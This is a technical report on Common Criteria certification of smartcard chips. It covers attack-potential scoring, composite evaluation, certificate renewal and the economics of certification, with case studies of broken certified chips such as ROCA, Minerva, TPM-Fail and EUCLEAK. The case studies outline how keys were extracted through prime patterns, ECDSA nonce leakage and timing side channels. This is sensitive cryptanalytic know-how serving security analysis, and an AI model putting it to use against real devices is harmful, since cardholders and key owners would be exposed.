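Under the Common Criteria method, the evaluator is meant to search for weaknesses systematically before testing, working through the design and forming hypotheses about how an attacker might get past each defence. The evaluator also searches public sources, including conference papers and university theses. The laboratory then bases its penetration tests on the hypotheses and must document each test well enough for another evaluator to repeat it.

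A patient attacker might spend longer than the few months a laboratory has for testing, so the laboratory often has to extrapolate. It may recover part of a key and calculate how long the rest would take, or measure how quickly a leak becomes clearer as recordings accumulate. The score reflects the time the complete attack would need, which can be longer than the evaluator spent on it. The evaluator often estimates the exploitation phase too, instead of carrying it out. The evaluator can assign the level for more than four months only if measurements or analysis support that estimate, not on the basis of a lucky success or intuition.

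Evaluators can work faster with *open samples*, which are special versions of the product on which they can run any test software or switch off some of the protections. For example, they can scan a chip for spots that are sensitive to a laser without triggering the software that would disable a real card. With a related kind, *samples with known secrets*, evaluators know or choose the key, so they can train a profiled attack or immediately check whether a partial result is correct.

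An ordinary attacker may be unable to get such samples, so the laboratory calculates the score twice, once by estimating what the attack would need without them and once by taking the effort actually spent and adding points for how closely the developer guards the samples. The lower result normally counts. Suppose a laboratory devised an attack in three weeks with one open sample of the sensitive class, while an outsider would need over four months and more than 100 ordinary cards. All else being equal, the laboratory's route scores 3 points for time and 5 for the open sample, or 8 in total. The outsider's route scores 6 for time and 3 for samples, or 9, so the 8 counts.

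An exception applies to attacks that would be impractical without open samples. If the samples are not publicly available, and the developer formally asserts that users cannot reach the relevant function on devices in the field, the laboratory discards the second calculation and treats the attack as not practical. The developer must also consider *sibling products*, meaning similar chips already on the market with fewer protections, because an attacker might buy one and use it as an open sample.

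The laboratory explains each value, and the developer can challenge its reasoning before certification. If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to do further tests. It must tell the certification body and may not take the time for these tests from other planned attacks. If the laboratory and developer still disagree about the score, the certification body decides.

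### Where judgement enters

A points score is more informative than a simple pass or fail because the laboratory must describe a complete attack and justify each part of the score. The developer can also see which changes would help. In the first version of the invented attack, for example, extending the technician's work from under a week to more than a month would add 4 points, while extending the expert's from six weeks to more than four months would add only 1.

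The total is less precise than it looks, however. The Common Criteria method describes the values in its general table as "not mathematically proven" and allows certification bodies to adjust them for particular technologies. One factor can also substitute for another, since more expertise or better equipment may save time, and the evaluator has to find the lowest-scoring combination. On the card scale, an attack that takes 29 days to devise scores 3 points for time and one that takes 32 days scores 5. Two competent laboratories could disagree about those three days, or about whether an adaptation needed an expert, and reach opposite verdicts on a product near the limit.

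In *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (2012), Boswell, the technical manager of a British evaluation laboratory, named repeatability as the first challenge. Boswell argued that detailed shared examples of attacks help laboratories give consistent ratings, but also create work because experts have to review the ratings regularly and evaluators have to fit a growing number of attacks into each evaluation.

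Scores also fall with age. When a laboratory first develops a new type of attack, the time and expertise spent developing it count towards the total. Once the certification bodies decide that the attack is established, that work no longer counts. Equipment also becomes cheaper and may drop into a lower price band. An unchanged chip that scored 33 at certification can therefore score lower a few years later.

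Attacks are not scored on the attacker's motivation, which the Common Criteria method discusses mainly as a reason for choosing a demanding grade. A score therefore doesn't indicate how likely an attack is. It also doesn't indicate how much an attack would cost, although several factors relate to money. In a presentation on the reasons for a separate table for smartcards, the French evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI noted that powerful attacks are not necessarily expensive and that the state of the art advances extremely quickly.

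The top of the scale is also low relative to the resources of the most capable states. The invented attack that scored 33 needed one expert for six weeks, one stolen design and a station that could cost a little over €200,000. An intelligence agency could easily afford that. The table has no threshold above 31, no price band above €200,000 and no time band beyond "over four months" except the judgement that an attack is impractical. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate is therefore good evidence that a product can resist criminals who want to profit from cards, but much weaker evidence that it can resist the attackers in RAND's SL5.

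### The general table and its critics

Most other types of product use the general Common Criteria table, which combines the two phases. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the general table's ranges with those for cards. The general table gives up to 19 points for time, 11 for design knowledge, 10 for opportunity, 9 for equipment and 8 for expertise. Time accounts for a third of the possible points, compared with about a quarter in the card table, which gives more weight to equipment. Totals from the two tables are not interchangeable.

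The opportunity factor reflects how long the attacker needs access to the product, how many samples the attack requires and whether someone might notice. The card guide replaces this factor with the number of samples, on the assumption that attackers own their cards and can work on them undisturbed. That assumption suits hardware on a customer's premises but may be too pessimistic for a machine in a guarded data centre.

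Experience with the highest grade, AVA_VAN.5, comes almost entirely from smartcards. Slegers calculated that smartcards accounted for 98% of the certificates since 1999 that named this grade, and 92% of those in the five years before the 2017 presentation. Evaluators still apply the card method to other devices because they have few accepted alternatives, according to O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and enclaves.

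O'Donoghue objects that the method was built around physical attacks on cards, which often protect shared keys and are hard to update. Many connected devices have unique keys and receive regular patches, and their makers worry more about remote attacks. Breaking one device does little damage unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack on all the others. The number of samples and the difficulty of removing a chip's package don't matter to someone attacking over a network.

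The method also works poorly for attacks that combine several software flaws. One of O'Donoghue's examples is an attack on the enclave in Qualcomm's phone processors that used four vulnerabilities, each worth only 6 to 8 points in identification. Because the laboratory scores the whole attack and counts expertise and equipment once, finding four such flaws instead of one adds little to the score except points for time.

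The GlobalPlatform group is therefore working on a separate way to rate software attacks, based on how deeply an attacker must understand the product and how long the analysis takes. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating that time. An agent that can do weeks of an expert's code analysis would lower the points for both time and expertise, but an attacker who must open a chip would still need samples and instruments.

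## How certificates are layered, renewed and paid for

The chip in a passport, its operating system and the passport application often come from three different companies. In *composite evaluation*, laboratories evaluate these layers one after another and reuse the results from the layer below. Certification would be much slower and more expensive if a laboratory had to repeat every attack on the chip for each program that might run on it.

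European certification bodies set out this method in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018). The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria adopted it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) adds rules on who receives which documents and how long results stay usable.

### From the chip to the application

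A passport application might be written for Java Card, an operating environment for small programs on cards. For such a product, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024) recommends evaluating the chip first, then the operating system on the chip, and finally the application on both. Evaluating the operating system without the chip would help show that the software works correctly, but not how well the card resists attack.

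After testing the chip, the laboratory writes its full technical report and a shorter report for composite evaluation. The shorter report describes the attacks the laboratory considered, its tests, the scores and how well the chip's defences worked. It must allow the next laboratory to reproduce any attack that the software has to help stop. It contains trade secrets, so the operating system's developer does not receive it.

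| Document or sample | Software developer | Next laboratory | Next certification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's Security Target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for using the chip securely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip's certification report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report for composite evaluation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open samples of the chip | No | On request | No |
| Evidence that the software follows the instructions | Writes it | Yes | Yes |

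The template for the shorter report, SOG-IS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2024), marks each attack "OK" if the chip resists it alone, or "OK-S" if the software has to add a defence. In one of its examples, an attack on the integrity of data in one of the chip's memories scores 29 points, two short of the AVA_VAN.5 threshold. The chip can still pass because its instructions require the software to add protection.

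The second laboratory attacks the combined product, because resistance to power analysis, for example, can depend on both the chip and the software. It does not repeat the chip's functional tests or examine the chip's internal design. It also ignores chip functions that the operating system does not use, such as AES if the software uses only RSA.

It may rely on the chip's results only if they are up to date and the combined product passes four checks:

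- The two Security Targets do not contradict each other.
- The card contains the evaluated versions of the chip and software, with the required settings.
- The software follows the chip's instructions.
- The combined product works as its Security Target states.

The third check places most of the duties on the software developer. The instructions for using the chip may require a particular start-up sequence that tests the chip and switches on its protections, or an extra check for faults during encryption. The developer may leave out such a measure but must then explain in writing why the omission creates no vulnerability, and the laboratory examines the explanation.

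The passport application then goes through the same process, with the certified chip and operating system as its platform. If the laboratory evaluating the application finds a new weakness in the chip or operating system, it must tell the certification body, which can have that layer reassessed. Several laboratories therefore look at a widely used chip over its life.

The Common Criteria also have a simpler method for certifying a combination of two certified products, in which the laboratory mainly examines how they interact. This method cannot show resistance to attack above the enhanced-basic level, which corresponds to 21–24 points on the card scale. The same limit would apply to a server built from separately certified parts, so claiming high resistance would require attacking the assembled machine.

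### How many products share a chip

Reuse also means that many products depend on the same few chips. Janovsky and colleagues measured this by searching the public documents of every certified product in their collection for the certificate numbers of other products, and found 2,712 references. Two of the researchers read 400 of these and labelled each as either reuse of a component or mention of a predecessor, agreeing in 94% of cases. The team then trained a classifier to label the rest, with an error rate of roughly 10%.

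About 62% of smartcard products reused another certified product, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. By November 2023, the average smartcard relied on nearly two others. One Infineon chip was a direct or indirect component of 77 products. Among smartcards with valid certificates, 23% were built on at least one of the ten most widely reused products, all chips.

To estimate how far a serious flaw might spread, the researchers took 15 groups of linked products and read the references leading to the most reused product in each. They left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand. Of the 245 references they read, 170 (69%) came from products that contained the whole component. Their figure shows how many products a flaw could reach, though some may never use the flawed function. Flaws in shared components have spread to many certified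 cards.

Chips with more dependants tended to have higher assurance levels, although the correlation was weak (0.23). Sharing a well-tested chip is probably safer than having every card maker design its own, but an attacker who breaks the shared chip gains much more.

### Inspecting design centres and factories

A chip's layout passes from the design centre to a mask maker, which produces the photomasks for printing the circuit, and then to the factory. Someone could steal the layout at any of these sites, so the evaluator visits them to check the security measures that ALC_DVS.2 requires. The report for composite evaluation lists each site, its role and the date of the latest visit.

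ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024) points out that the general evaluation method describes what evaluators should examine at a site but sets no minimum standard. Evaluators therefore had to decide for themselves what was enough. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* sets a common minimum, based on current practice in AVA_VAN.5 evaluations. All developers have to meet it, and some products need more protection.

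The points for secret design knowledge depend on these visits. In the harder invented attack, which scored 33, the layout counted as critical. If the mask maker shared it with any contractor who signed a non-disclosure agreement, it would count only as restricted. The attack's score would then fall to 29, and the chip would fail AVA_VAN.5 even though its circuits had not changed.

A site can also get its own certificate, which laboratories can reuse for several products instead of inspecting the same factory each time.

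### Keeping results current

A report for composite evaluation can support new evaluations for at most 18 months. By then, the next laboratory must have submitted its own report, including the full results of its penetration tests. In a chain of products, the 18 months are counted from the date of the oldest report. If the chip's report dates from January 2025 and the operating system's from September 2025, the application's laboratory must submit its report by July 2026, even though the operating system's report alone would allow until March 2027.

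After the deadline, the certification body normally asks for a reassessment of the chip. This can be a new vulnerability analysis or, under the 2018 rules, a statement from the chip's certification body that the results still hold. The certification body may also ask sooner if attack methods or ratings have changed significantly. The rule applies only when somebody wants to certify a new product built on the chip, so it does not trigger new tests for cards already in use.

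Countries have followed the rule unevenly. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the reused certificate was too old in 1% of Dutch composite evaluations, 19% of French ones and 23% of German ones. In Spain, 57% of products broke the limit. The French rate fell to 4% for certificates issued since 2020. These figures may be somewhat too high, because certification bodies do not publish every reassessment.

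Product certificates generally last five years, but identity documents stay in use for longer. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents*, a paper from the industry's trade association, gives the example of passport software that enters use a year after certification and goes into new passports for three years. Each passport is valid for ten years, so the software has to remain secure for 14 years after certification. Eurosmart (2022) concluded that suppliers would need to renew such certificates several times.

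Renewal involves testing the product against current attacks, but it doesn't improve passports that people already carry. If the product fails, the issuing government may be able to update the passports' software. Otherwise it has to restrict what the passports can be used for, replace them or accept the risk. Eurosmart recommends that governments plan for this, for instance by buying software from more than one source.

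A certificate covers one exact version of a product, so a significant update normally needs further evaluation. If the chip changes, the chip's certification body has to assess the change before anyone can assess the finished card. The EU scheme's rules, reproduced on the legal website Lexaris, allow a developer to include a patching procedure in the original certification. Once the laboratory has assessed that procedure, the developer can use it to apply patches. Such a procedure would matter even more for the machines that run AI models, since their software changes far more often than a card's.

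The European Commission also updated the scoring table in December 2025, along with the rules on site security. Even with an unchanged table, the harder invented attack would drop four points to 29 if the price of its station fell from just over €200,000 to €190,000. Revisions can raise scores as well. The 2024 template gives 4 points for open samples of the sensitive class and the current table gives 5, so the template's 29-point attack would now score 30.

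### Whether AI makes attacks easier

AI could lower an attack's score further when more of the points come from time and expertise. In the harder invented attack, these account for 16 of the 33 points. If an AI system helped a proficient attacker devise that attack in under a week, when it would otherwise take an expert six weeks, the identification phase would lose three points for time and three for expertise. The total would fall to 27.

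The other 17 points are for the secret layout and the expensive station. They would remain even if the attacker had no expertise and needed less than an hour for each phase. AI could still reduce them indirectly, for example by helping someone steal the layout from the manufacturer's network or find an attack that needs cheaper equipment.

Researchers test the hacking skills of AI systems on simulated computer networks, so the tests do not cover the physical steps of a chip attack, such as removing the chip's package, aiming a laser or recording a faint signal. The systems' skills probably carry over best to reading code, planning tests and analysing recordings. Evaluators can use the same tools, so AI may also help them find more weaknesses in the few months they have.

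If AI became much better at attacking chips within a few months, a chip's report could be out of date long before it expired under the 18-month rule. Certification bodies can demand an early reassessment, but someone first has to discover the new attack and tell them about it.

### Sharing attacks between competitors

Much of this information passes through an expert group described in Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*. Its members come from certification bodies, laboratories, chip and card developers and the organisations that use their products. The group publishes the method for rating attacks and advises on how to interpret it. Laboratories must use the group's latest documents when they test a composite product.

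The scoring guide is public, but the companion catalogue of attack methods is confidential. A laboratory has to address every method in the catalogue and may add others. When the group adds an attack discovered on one company's chip, competitors' chips also have to withstand it. Companies have a reason to cooperate, since a spectacular failure of one certified card could damage confidence in all of them.

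Secrecy makes it harder for criminals to get working attack instructions, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the catalogue is complete. Companies also help write the ratings that determine whether their own products pass, and the group's director works for the chip maker STMicroelectronics. Government certification bodies also take part, which limits the industry's influence but does not remove it.

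The group originated under SOG-IS, an agreement through which European countries recognise one another's certificates. The EU is replacing that agreement with the EUCC, established by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Much of the technical method has carried over, including the composite rules. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) is the EU scheme's version of those rules, which ENISA updated in December 2025.

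The main change is that EU law now requires monitoring after certification. According to Eurosmart, a SOG-IS certificate showed only that a product met its requirements on the day of issue, and later monitoring differed from country to country. Under the new rules, if a product no longer meets its requirements and the developer cannot fix it quickly, the national authority must withdraw the certificate. A valid certificate should therefore be better evidence that the product is still secure, if the authorities enforce the rules.

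### Why manufacturers get certified

Manufacturers accept this process largely because they cannot sell to important customers without it. National and EU rules require at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 for the chips in European passports, residence permits and identity cards. EU rules on electronic signatures, published on EUR-Lex in 2025, list the Common Criteria and the EUCC among their reference standards.

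EMVCo, which the major payment networks jointly own, runs a parallel system of security evaluations for bank cards. Without reuse, chip makers that serve both markets would have to pay for much of the same work twice, so GlobalPlatform's *Composition Model* explains how evaluators can use certificates and results from both schemes when they assess a card with several applications.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, extends the demand beyond particular buyers. Two draft European standards would apply it to smartcards and secure elements. The first, described in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), covers chips and their operating systems. It requires AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. It builds on existing Protection Profiles, including the one for card chips, and adds requirements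 where they fall short of the law.

The second draft covers the applications, and iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for smartcards or similar devices, including secure elements* lists grades from AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 for different levels of risk. Consultation on both drafts closed in April 2026, and publication is planned for February and September 2027. If the EU then lists the standards in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a product that conforms to them meets the legal requirements they cover.

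### Who pays the laboratory

Most Common Criteria evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros, according to Janovsky and colleagues. Patel gives a similar figure in dollars and says they take months to years. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, software on an already certified chip can be evaluated in six months, but only if the developer knows the process and the laboratory knows the type of application. Its model schedule also assumes that enough evaluators are available, every document arrives on time and nothing has to be redone.

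The organisation that requests the evaluation, often the developer, usually pays for it. The developer also chooses the laboratory and negotiates the price and schedule. Economists who have studied certification object that this gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. A developer wants a quick, cheap pass, and a laboratory known for finding serious problems may lose customers to one that finds fewer.

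Patel calls the result these critics expect a "market for lemons". Buyers cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, so they will not pay more for a product that had a thorough one, and developers then have little reason to pay for thorough evaluations.

Certification schemes guard against this in several ways. The certification body licenses the laboratory, approves the scope before work starts, attends meetings and reviews the reports. If the evaluator decides not to try a well-known attack, the certification body must agree with the reasons. ENISA also sets minimum skills for smartcard laboratories, and the shared catalogue of attacks makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient test.

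Composite evaluation adds another check, because a later laboratory may find something the first one missed. The check is most useful when a different company pays for the second evaluation and chooses its own laboratory. It is much weaker if one laboratory tests every layer.

These measures make an obviously careless evaluation difficult, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. A developer can still benefit from a narrow scope. Janovsky and colleagues found that some companies responded to a vulnerability by excluding the affected part from the certificate instead of fixing it. The large national differences over the 18-month rule also suggest that some certification bodies are stricter than others, which could let developers choose a lenient country as well as a lenient laboratory.

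The most effective pressure probably comes from customers, such as payment networks and governments, that lose money when a card fails and buy enough cards to set their own conditions. A smaller buyer sees only the public certificate and has little influence over how the laboratory does its work.

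## Where certified chips failed

Between 2017 and 2024, independent researchers showed that they could obtain private keys from several widely used families of certified chips. They exploited mistakes in the code that generates keys or computes signatures, without cutting a wire inside a chip or injecting a fault. Some of those mistakes had been in certified products for a decade or more.

### ROCA: RSA primes with a pattern

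Finding the two large primes for an RSA key is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's cryptographic library included a faster method called Fast Prime. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* dates the method's foundations to 2000 and its first use to about ten years later.

The method left a pattern in every key it produced. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, found it in January 2017 by statistical analysis of many keys exported from cards. They did not have to reverse-engineer the chip or the library. Each prime had the form

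p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a fixed product of many small primes, and only k and a vary. Suppose M were just 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7). A large prime chosen at random can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12. The product of two such primes also leaves one of those 12 remainders, so the pattern is visible in the public key. With so small an M, a quarter of ordinary keys would show it by chance. With the library's much larger M, practically none do, and a laptop can check a key in microseconds.

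The same pattern makes it feasible to find the primes. For a 2,048-bit key, the attacker can use a smaller M that leaves about 2³⁴ possible values of a. An algorithm from 1996 then takes about a fifth of a second to test each value and, if it is the right one, find k. The Estonian security expert Ansper (2017) put the total at about 140 years on one processor core, but an attacker can divide the work among thousands of cores. Nemec and colleagues estimated the cost at $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key and $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key. The attacker needs only the public key and no physical access to the card.

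Devices with the flaw had held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ since at least 2012. BSI had certified the library, and according to Infineon, nobody knew of a mathematical weakness before the evaluations or found one during them. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) gave a later estimate of at least a billion chips. They included many Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips that hold keys for laptops and servers.

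### Estonia's identity cards

About 800,000 Estonian identity cards contained the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people who use the card for banking, signing contracts and voting. The researchers had told Infineon on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. RIA, Estonia's information security authority, learned of the problem from the researchers on 30 August, according to its report *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). RIA later concluded that both the manufacturer and the international warning channels had failed Estonia.

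A warning memo from an Austrian provider had gone to every EU member state in June. It named two card products and mentioned a weakness in their cryptographic library. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) followed the references between certificates from those two products to their chips, and from the chips to more than a hundred other certificates. The certificate for Estonia's card was not among them, because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same library. Only an expert who realised that the products shared a library could have made the connection.

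Estonia suspended the digital certificates on 760,000 cards from 3 November. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, reported that a version of the attack announced by then could be more than ten times faster in some cases. Cardholders could renew their certificates at a police office or from home with a card reader, and about 330,000 had done so by early December. RIA, Estonia's Information System Authority, said the country would have suffered far more if the cards' software had not included several cryptographic libraries.

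This repair was possible because a signature key, unlike a stolen set of weights, is replaceable.

### Timing leaks in elliptic-curve signatures

The other well-documented failures concern the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). To sign a message, the chip uses its private key d and draws a fresh secret number k, called the *nonce*. It derives a number r from k and then computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

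where h is a hash (a short digest) of the message and N is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns the nonce of a single signature can therefore solve for the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

For example, let N be 23, h be 4, r be 9 and s be 18. An attacker who discovers that the nonce k was 5 computes 5 × 18 − 4 = 86, which leaves 17 when divided by 23. The inverse of 9 is 18, because 9 × 18 leaves 1. Multiplying 18 by 17 gives 306, which leaves 7, the private key. With real keys, the attacker doesn't need a whole nonce, because a technique called lattice reduction can recover the private key from a few bits of each nonce used in several signatures.

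In 2019, two research teams independently found that the time some chips took to sign varied slightly with the nonce. One team called its group of flaws Minerva. The best-documented Minerva case is the Athena IDProtect card, which France certified in 2012. The card used an Atmel cryptographic library certified in 2009. Janovsky and colleagues recount that the library's Security Target describes two sets of elliptic-curve functions, a secure set and a fast set with no protection against power analysis. The card's developer had probably used the fast set by mistake.

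The other team's attack, TPM-Fail, worked on several TPMs, including one from STMicroelectronics with a French certificate from 2018. To exploit either flaw, an attacker has to collect signatures and measure precisely how long the chip takes to produce each one, but needs no probe near the chip.

Google's Titan security key, a small device for signing in to online accounts, contained a chip from NXP. In 2021 the French company NinjaLab extracted an ECDSA key from it by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The researchers had practised on a related NXP card that could run their own programs. The attack required about ten hours with the Titan key, then six hours of calculation. The flaw was in NXP's P5x family of chips, which was already old when the attack appeared. One certificate for the vulnerable library dates from 2010, and Roche notes in *EUCLEAK*, a set of slides on later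 work, that the family's last Common Criteria certification was in 2015.

### EUCLEAK

That later work is the most serious challenge to high-level certification. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), a NinjaLab report, described a leak that had existed in Infineon's elliptic-curve library for 14 years. In that time, the chips and library had passed about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for everything else.

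The leak was in the calculation of k⁻¹, the inverse of the nonce. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which finds an inverse by repeated division, and the number of divisions depends on the input. Inverting 11 modulo 23 takes one division to reach a remainder of 1 (23 = 2 × 11 + 1), while inverting 5 takes three. Infineon had tried to hide the nonce by multiplying it by a random number before inverting it. But an attacker could recover the product from the timing of the divisions, and the random number was small enough for the attacker to try every possible value.

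Roche's main target was the YubiKey 5, a widely used sign-in device. Because users cannot choose or read a YubiKey's keys, Roche first bought a cheap programmable card from Feitian with a similar Infineon chip. The work took two years, with long breaks. Roche gave up in the summer of 2023, after an early version of the attack failed, and resumed in 2024. The finished attack requires opening the device's case, holding a small probe over the chip for a few minutes and processing the recordings for up to a day. The basic equipment costs about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, but was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough.

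These details are enough for a rough score on ENISA's card scale. The estimate below assumes that Roche's work took more than four months in total and that a competent technician could repeat the attack within a day.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over four months | 6 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
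| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **14** | | **9** |

The programmable card adds no points, since anyone could buy one. The total is 23, eight points below the AVA_VAN.5 threshold of 31. If the cheaper equipment counts as standard, the score falls to 19. A laboratory might score individual factors differently, but it would find it hard to reach 31. The products fell well short of the requirement they were certified to meet, and the attack that showed this needed neither secret design information nor a very expensive machine.

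### How far the flaws spread

Janovsky and colleagues searched certification documents for the library and version numbers involved in each of the four earlier cases. Each time, they found more certificates than the discoverers had reported or an ordinary search would link to the flaw. The figures for EUCLEAK come from Roche.

| Flaw | Early affected certificate | Made public | Certificates linked to the flaw | Others that refer to them |
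|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | 2012 | 2017 | 16 | 119 |
| Minerva | 2009 | 2019 | 2 | 32 |
| TPM-Fail | 2018 | 2019 | 6 | Not given |
| Titan key | 2010 | 2021 | 7 | 15 |
| EUCLEAK | 2010 | 2024 | About 80 evaluations | Not given |

The last column gives possible cases. ROCA, for instance, affected only cards whose developers had chosen Fast Prime over the slower method. But one of the chips with the ROCA library was the Infineon chip that Janovsky and colleagues traced to 77 other products.

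Official databases recorded this spread poorly. The public vulnerability entry for ROCA at first listed only TPMs, although most of Infineon's smartcards used the same library. The entry for EUCLEAK, reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), lists the YubiKey 5 and the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM, with only a note that other uses of the library may be affected.

### Why the evaluations missed them

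Nobody outside the laboratories and certification bodies can be certain why an evaluation missed a flaw, because the technical reports are private. But the public documents allow some inferences, which differ from case to case.

The documentation for the library used in the Athena card said that the library's fast functions lacked protection. Both the library and the card were certified. If the card's developer called the fast functions anyway, the mistake lay in how the card used the library, and composite evaluation, which is meant to check that software follows a component's instructions, failed to catch it.

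ROCA was a mathematical flaw, and the random number generator worked properly, so a laboratory could test the chip thoroughly for leaks and faults without finding it. The flaw was in Fast Prime, which was part of the certified library and therefore within the scope of the evaluation. But certification bodies do not normally rate the strength of cryptographic algorithms, and it may have been unclear who was responsible for checking that the primes were random enough. Ansper explained the failure by saying that a certificate does not show a product to be secure against known and unknown threats. That is true, but it does not fully excuse the failure, because the researchers found the pattern by studying keys that any laboratory could have generated.

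The laboratories' catalogue of attacks may not have included the one behind EUCLEAK. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this version of the Euclidean algorithm, and quotes a 2020 paper that called it safe because no such attack was known. An evaluator who recognised the algorithm might have accepted it as safe. Roche also had far longer than the roughly three person-months a laboratory spends testing a new chip.

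Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though. Evaluators can read the library's source code, whereas Roche had to reconstruct the algorithm from its emissions. Roche noticed early on that the duration of the inversion varied, which is surprising in an operation on a secret. In about 80 evaluations, somebody should have had time to follow this up.

A more likely explanation is that the 80 examinations were not independent. Many were for renewals or close variants of the same few chips, and evaluators tend to concentrate on what has changed. If the first evaluator accepts a piece of code and the developer doesn't change it, each later certificate makes that code look better tested than it is.

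The Titan attack may have succeeded because the chips' last evaluation was six years old and measuring techniques had improved since then. Age is a weaker explanation for TPM-Fail, which was published only a year after the certificate was issued and used a timing attack, a method publicly known since the 1990s.

### Code and silicon

All five flaws were in cryptographic code or in the way a product used it, and the same chips were safe with other code. Yubico switched to its own library in May 2024, while it was discussing the leak with Roche, and Roche confirmed that new YubiKeys resist the attack. Germany had used the same family of Infineon chips in identity documents. But BSI told heise online (*Yubikey cloning attack*) that the country's identity cards, passports and residence permits were not vulnerable, because they did not combine the chips with Infineon's library.

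The hardware defences are not necessarily sound. Independent researchers test the shield and the encrypted memory much less often than the code, because they tend to use equipment they can afford. A small company can buy an oscilloscope and a probe, but not the most expensive focused ion beams. Physical attacks have also succeeded against certified hardware. Patel mentions a PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a communication line inside.

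The hardware defences also could not have stopped most of these attacks. A shield blocks probing needles and encrypted memory hides stored data, but neither conceals how long a calculation takes. The code has to do that, which matters for model weights because the machines that run models contain far more code than a card does.

### What happens after a failure

Manufacturers can update only some of the affected products. When heise online published *EUCLEAK*, BSI had issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software and was still analysing other products. YubiKeys do not accept firmware updates, so those sold with the old library will remain vulnerable. Yubico said it would consider replacements case by case, and some private customers reported that it had refused to replace their keys. Roche expects most other affected chips to stay vulnerable until their owners replace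 them.

Eurosmart's *Managing the risk for chip-based documents* (2022) says that under the draft EU scheme, if a reassessment finds an exploitable flaw, the certification body archives the old certificate and issues a new one with a lower vulnerability grade or a narrower scope. A buyer who checks only whether a failed product has a valid certificate could therefore miss that the certificate no longer covers the broken function.

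If the law requires the chip in an identity document to have an AVA_VAN.5 certificate and the chip loses it, millions of people may be holding a card they can no longer lawfully use. Eurosmart therefore wants lawmakers to let people keep using cards they already have, provided that the issuing authority assesses the risk and takes measures to limit it. It cites as a model the EU regulation on tachograph cards, which record truck drivers' hours. That regulation bans the sale of flawed cards but lets authorities decide what to do about those that drivers already have.

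Eurosmart represents the companies that would otherwise face demands for mass replacement, so it has an interest in this solution. It also recommends two measures that would help buyers: a separate report on each newly discovered vulnerability, and a permanent public archive of certificates, including expired and withdrawn ones. It advises authorities to stop buying a product as soon as a reassessment goes badly.

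### Vulnerabilities across all certified products

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often certified products fail across the whole of the Common Criteria, something a handful of famous cases cannot show. They downloaded the documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and compared the products' names, makers and versions with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known flaws. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the product matches were correct.

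The method linked 362 certificates, about 7% of the total, to at least one known vulnerability. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of these products may have included a fix, but the public documents usually don't make this clear.

The researchers then asked whether products with more demanding evaluations had fewer or milder vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that higher grades go with fewer or milder vulnerabilities.

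| Grade compared | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Higher certification grades were moderately associated with less severe flaws but had almost no association with the number of flaws. For EAL, the tiny correlation with the number of flaws could easily be due to chance. The most common types of flaw, such as buffer overflows and poor input checking, were much the same as in open-source software.

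The researchers had to leave smartcards out of these results because the database linked only 23 smartcard certificates to any vulnerability, 16 of them to ROCA and seven to the Titan flaw. They say the number is low because card companies do not generally report flaws through the public database. Nearly every certificate at the highest grade, AVA_VAN.5, belongs to a smartcard, so the study offers almost no evidence about that grade.

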